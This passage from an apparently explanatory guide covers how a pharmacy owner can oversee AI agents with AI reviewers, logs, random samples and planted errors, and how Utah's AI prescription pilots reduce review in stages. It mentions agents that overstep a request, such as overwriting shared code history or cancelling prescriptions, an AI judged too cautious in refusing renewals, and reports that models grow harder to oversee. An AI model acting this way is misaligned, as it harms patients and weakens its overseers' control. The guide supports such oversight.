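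Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models got about a third of their judgments wrong, so the owner would have to deal with many false alarms.

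### Another AI or a person

People's errors overlap less with an AI's errors than another AI's do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by agents. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested detection of fake legal evidence in images, found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models and 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

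Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20 percent of an agent's faults and the owner adds a second check. In the table, the correlations for another company's model and for a careful person come from Shi and colleagues, and the other two correlations are assumptions.

| Second check | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first AI reviewer | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 20% | 0.9 (assumed) | 18.4% |
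| Another company's model | 20% | 0.60 | 13.6% |
| A person who reads each item | 20% | 0.41 | 10.6% |
| A person who approves out of habit | 86% | 0 (assumed, a favourable case) | 17.2% |

A careful person is the best second check here. But a person who misses as much as Anthropic's testers did is a worse check than another company's model, even if her misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's. So the owner's independence is valuable only if she reads what she approves.

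The percentages are rough because the studies counted every wrong answer, including false alarms, and Shi and colleagues mostly combined the answers of three paid raters, none of whom was checking prescriptions. In Anthropic's tester experiment, the correlation between people's misses and the classifier's can't go above about 0.14, because the miss rates are as far apart as 86 and 11 percent. The measured correlation of 0.09 therefore doesn't show that their misses were nearly independent.

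The owner should do her own check before opening the AI reviewer's verdict. Otherwise the verdict will prime her, as happens with the nurses on hospital wards. Shi and colleagues found that, on questions Claude Sonnet got wrong, people working alone answered 36.7 percent correctly, compared with 20.6 percent for people who saw Sonnet's suggested answers.

### What an AI reviewer cannot supply

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked an agent to "clean up" a code change, which didn't give it permission to overwrite the shared history. The pharmacy's owner might ask the refill agent to "sort out" a patient's old prescriptions, meaning list them, and the agent might cancel them instead. A reviewer that has only her words may accept the cancellation. It also can't account for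 what she never typed, such as a phone call in which she agreed to leave a wholesaler.

An AI reviewer has no pharmacist's licence, so it can't take over the checks that the law requires a person to do, no matter how few faults it misses. It also can't answer to a pharmacy board or compensate a patient.

She also shouldn't rely on a reviewer that mainly reads an agent's explanation of its own reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee through their visible reasoning. Auto mode's classifier avoids part of this problem because it judges commands without the agent's explanations.

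### When to replace routine approvals

Anthropic justifies auto mode by arguing that most people don't read routine prompts, while a classifier checks the fiftieth command as thoroughly as the first. Auto mode also saves time. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

The main objection is that Anthropic ran or commissioned nearly all of the tests. All of them also concern agents working on computers, and a classifier that recognises a dangerous deletion may miss a dangerous drug dose. Anthropic accepts that someone who carefully reads every prompt could be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

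Some satisfied customers of Anthropic's auto mode still approve certain actions themselves. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a health technology company, who set auto mode not to approve emails or other messages to people. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, checks each action by hand when an agent works on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting the feature, which makes their caution more telling.

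Whether the owner gains from an AI reviewer depends mostly on how carefully she approves requests now. The classifier missed 17 percent of the real actions that went too far, and Family's pharmacists missed about 17 percent of planted errors when checking was their whole task. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that an AI reviewer won't clearly beat a pharmacist who is concentrating, though it could easily beat one who clicks "approve" while serving a customer.

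An AI reviewer makes most sense as a replacement for routine approvals of orders and claims. It can compare each order with the stock count, the pack size and last month's purchases, compare each claim with the prescription, and put mismatches in the owner's queue. For new payees, refills and any message about a dose, it should only be an extra check.

If this cuts her requests from 120 a day to 20, she saves about 55 minutes a day. If she spends some of that time reading dose replies properly, patients are probably safer than before, even if the AI reviewer checks orders no better than she did. They may not be safer if she uses the time to add a fifth agent.

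Before relying on a reviewer, she should test it on 20 old orders with planted mistakes, including a mix-up of cases and bottles. If it misses several, it isn't ready to replace her. Even if it catches all 20, it could still have a miss rate of up to about 14 percent, so it shouldn't be the only protection against a mistake she can't undo.

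## Checking after the fact with logs, samples and reconciliation

Many approval requests reach the pharmacy's owner while she is serving customers, but she can choose to check finished work before the shop opens, when she is rested and nobody interrupts her. She can then do reconciliation, comparing an agent's account of its work with a record the agent can't edit. She can also read a random sample of its actions in full and test herself on errors that somebody has planted.

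None of these checks can undo harm. They can replace most approvals for claims and ordinary orders, where the owner can usually correct a mistake later, but for anything involving a dose they can only supplement approvals.

### Matching the agent's account with an outside record

Suppose the claims agent reports that it filed 500 claims last week. The owner gets the payment statement directly from the insurers and a list of collected prescriptions from the till, then uses a spreadsheet to match all three records by prescription number. She finds six paid claims for medicines that nobody collected, which she has to reverse, and three collected medicines for which the agent never filed a claim.

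She should match individual claims, because mistakes can cancel out in a total. If the agent bills an insurer $30 too much for one patient and $30 too little for another, the total is still right.

| Agent | Outside record | Fault this exposes | Fault that leaves the records in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier orders | Wholesaler's statement, bank statement, stock count | A bill paid twice, or 144 bottles instead of 12 | An inflated price on both the order and the bill |
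| Insurance claims | Insurer's payments, collected prescriptions | A claim for an uncollected medicine | A wrong billing code that the insurer paid |
| Refill requests | Count of tablets on the shelf | 90 tablets handed over when the record shows 30 | A wrong strength in the record that staff then dispensed |
| Patient messages | Messaging service's list of sent messages | A reply that never went out | Wrong advice sent to the right patient |

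She can't find the faults in the last column through reconciliation, however careful she is. To find a wrong billing code, somebody has to compare the claim with the original prescription.

### What a usable log contains

The agent's side of the comparison should come from a log. Utah has a contract with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, and Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) includes the company's commitment to log every decision point. That leaves open what an entry should contain. The pharmacy's owner needs enough to reconstruct an action without asking the agent about it:

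- a serial number, the date and the time
- the agent's login and software version
- the instruction it was working on
- the records it opened, with their contents at that moment
- the exact command it sent and the reply it got
- who approved the action, and what the screen showed them

In the metformin case, such an entry would show the mistake by putting the catalogue line "case of 12 bottles" next to the command "quantity: 12". The entry needs to include the contents of the records because records change. If the agent correctly prepares a 5 mg refill on Monday and the doctor raises the dose to 10 mg on Tuesday, a log that only links to the patient's record will make Monday's refill look wrong.

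The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, and no agent's login should have access to it. The owner can keep the log in a separate storage account, as with backups. Some storage services accept new files but block changes and deletions for a set period. That period should be at least six months, the minimum the EU AI Act requires for logs from high-risk systems. Numbering the entries in order makes it easier to notice when one is missing.

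A hash chain gives stronger protection. For each entry, the software calculates a short code from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If anyone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches and neither do the later ones. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the software should also send the latest code each night to an outsider, such as the pharmacy's bookkeeper. That would also help the owner show an insurer that she hadn't rewritten the log herself. If her supplier doesn't offer this, a nightly copy to the separate account is a reasonable substitute.

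### How many actions to read

If a share p of an agent's actions is faulty, a randomly chosen action is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of actions that are faulty | Chance of finding a fault in 30 actions | Actions to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
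| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

A small sample is good for finding common faults and nearly useless for finding rare ones. People also tend to read too much into a sample with no faults. If the owner reads 60 claims and finds nothing wrong, the true fault rate could still be about 5 percent, because at that rate she would get 60 sound claims about one time in 20. After n sound items, the highest plausible fault rate is roughly 3 / n.

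The formula works only if the selection is random. After the agent has filed the claims, she should use a spreadsheet to pick the sample from the pharmacy's list of prescriptions. If she picks from the agent's log, the sample can't include actions missing from the log.

The formula also assumes that she recognises every fault she reads. If she catches only a share c of them, p becomes p × c. If she reads 149 claims and 2 percent of claims are faulty, she has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one fault at a catch rate of 82.6 percent, which Family's pharmacists achieved with planted errors. At the 13.6 percent rate of Anthropic's testers, her chance is 33 percent.

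### A weekly plan for the claims agent

Reading all 500 claims at two minutes each would take the owner nearly 17 hours a week. She can get much of the benefit in 80 minutes by reading a sample that includes a larger share of the claims where an error would cost more. These figures are invented.

| Claims | Filed each week | Average value | Read each week | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $500 | 10 | $900 | 10 | 20 minutes |
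| Inhalers, insulin and eye drops | 90 | $150 | 20 | 40 minutes |
| Everything else | 400 | $20 | 10 | 20 minutes |

Inhalers, insulin and eye drops get their own row because their quantities are easy to confuse. Insurers may count the same package of insulin as one box, five pens or 15 millilitres.

Suppose 2 percent of claims in each row are faulty and the insurer takes back the whole payment for a faulty claim. Reading one claim then protects an average of $18 in the first row, $3 in the second and 40 cents in the third. Those amounts alone wouldn't justify reading any routine claims, but she reads ten in case the agent starts repeating the same mistake. If it used a wrong code for a fifth of the routine claims, that would put $1,600 a week at risk, and reading ten would give her an 89 percent chance of finding out in the first week.

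Scattered faults take longer to find. At a fault rate of 2 percent, she has a 33 percent chance each week of finding one among the inhalers, insulin and eye drops, so she finds the first one after about three weeks on average. For routine claims, it takes five or six weeks.

She should read the claims in two sessions of 20, since the pharmacists in Family's study caught fewer errors in their second set of 25. The reconciliation might take another 20 minutes. When she finds a fault, she should search the log for every claim with the same code or product before she corrects anything, because other claims probably have the same fault.

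### Planted errors and what airports have learned from them

The owner can find out how many faults she misses by planting errors in the work she checks. Airports have done this for years with a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns straight away that the threat was planted. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many planted threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

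*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted images. But 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore score well partly by learning to spot fakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. The tests were different, so unrealistic images can't account for the whole gap, but a good score on planted threats doesn't guarantee that a screener will catch a real one.

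Planted items may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, only 10 percent of which contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays that always had a T and gave feedback on those, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the improvement for each target depended on how often the researchers planted it. So an owner who plants only wrong quantities may not get better at noticing a wrong patient.

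Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared one reader who got planted targets with two readers who got none, keeping the workload the same. The single reader's situation is close to the sole overseer's, although other people reviewed some of the answers in both arrangements. In the more realistic of two experiments, the planted targets led to more correct detections and more false alarms, but did not convincingly improve readers' ability to tell targets from non-targets. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

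Their planted targets also raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, which takes about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. To match that, the owner would have to add 29 fake claims to her 40 real ones. Occasional bursts would take less work, but findings differ on how long the benefit lasts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a benefit that lasted into later blocks of work, while Chen and Howe cite studies in which it faded within a few dozen items. For a pharmacist with little time, planted errors are more useful for measuring performance than for improving it.

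She would recognize errors she planted herself, so an assistant could plant them by changing one detail in copies of old claims, and keep the answers in a sealed envelope. The copies have to stay out of the live system so that nobody files one. If the assistant planted five errors a week and she missed four of the 20 planted in four weeks, her estimated miss rate would be about 20 percent, with a plausible range of 6 to 44 percent. Missing 10 of 50 after ten weeks would narrow the range to between 10 and 34 percent.

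She can then adjust what she finds in her samples:

estimated fault rate = share of claims in which she finds a fault / (1 − miss rate)

If she finds faults in 2 percent of claims and misses 20 percent of faults, the estimated fault rate is 0.02 / 0.8 = 2.5 percent. This is probably still too low, because she is likely to be more alert during the test than in an ordinary week. She knows that planted errors are coming, and they make up more than a tenth of what she reads.

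### How Utah reduces review in stages

Once an agent has a good record, the owner may want to check it less. A pilot in Utah reduces review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

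Both articles describe stages that depend on how many patients the AI has treated. That count is useful only alongside the results. If the first 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6 percent. Such rates may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be alarming for a heart medicine. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, but this figure doesn't show whether the rest were dangerous or just matters of taste.

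Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic has the same difficulty. Under the contract, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review 5 to 10 percent each month. The contract lists what the company will measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97 percent. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious in 31 percent of cases. The sample was small and the company's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has begun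 an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreements that had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

These results are encouraging, but without a pass mark nobody can say whether 91 percent is enough to move to the next stage. That stage may also be weaker than the contract says, since Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10 percent of cases. If physicians found no faults in 100 cases, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if they found none in 1,000. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz also said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, but the results so far would then apply to an older version of the system.

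Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This objection is serious where a single mistake can injure someone, but weaker for insurance claims, because an owner who reads 40 claims properly each week may catch more mistakes than one who clicks through all 500.

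### When to check less and when to go back

The owner should write down her own conditions before she starts. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company's safety protocol binding and allows changes only if they are in writing and signed by every party. A written rule on the pharmacy's wall is much weaker, but with one it is harder to relax the checks on a busy afternoon without noticing.

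She could start the claims agent on one insurer that accounts for ten claims a day. If she misses 20 percent of faults, she needs 186 claims in a row without a visible fault to rule out a fault rate of 2 percent with reasonable confidence. She would have to approve every claim for nearly four weeks. She could then let the agent file the claims and read each one afterwards. Another 373 clean claims, or about seven and a half weeks, would rule out a rate of 1 percent, and she could move to the weekly sample. The claims should cover both easy and awkward products. Before starting, she should test herself on planted errors, because a clean run means little if she isn't noticing faults.

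A type of claim should go back to needing approval before filing if she finds one serious fault in it, or two similar small faults within a month, or if the number of planted errors she misses rises sharply. If she has been ill and nobody has checked the agent for a week, she should read a larger sample before trusting the backlog.

Software updates are harder to handle, because repeating nearly three months of checks after each one would mean the agent's trial period never ended. A workable compromise is to read the first 30 claims after an update. Assuming she misses 20 percent of the errors in the claims she reads, she would have about a 92 percent chance of noticing a problem if the update caused errors in a tenth of claims. If it caused errors in only one in a hundred, her chance would be about 21 percent, so she should also go back to the larger weekly samples for a month.

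She shouldn't use these stages for replies about doses or for the clinical review of a prescription, however long the agent's clean record.
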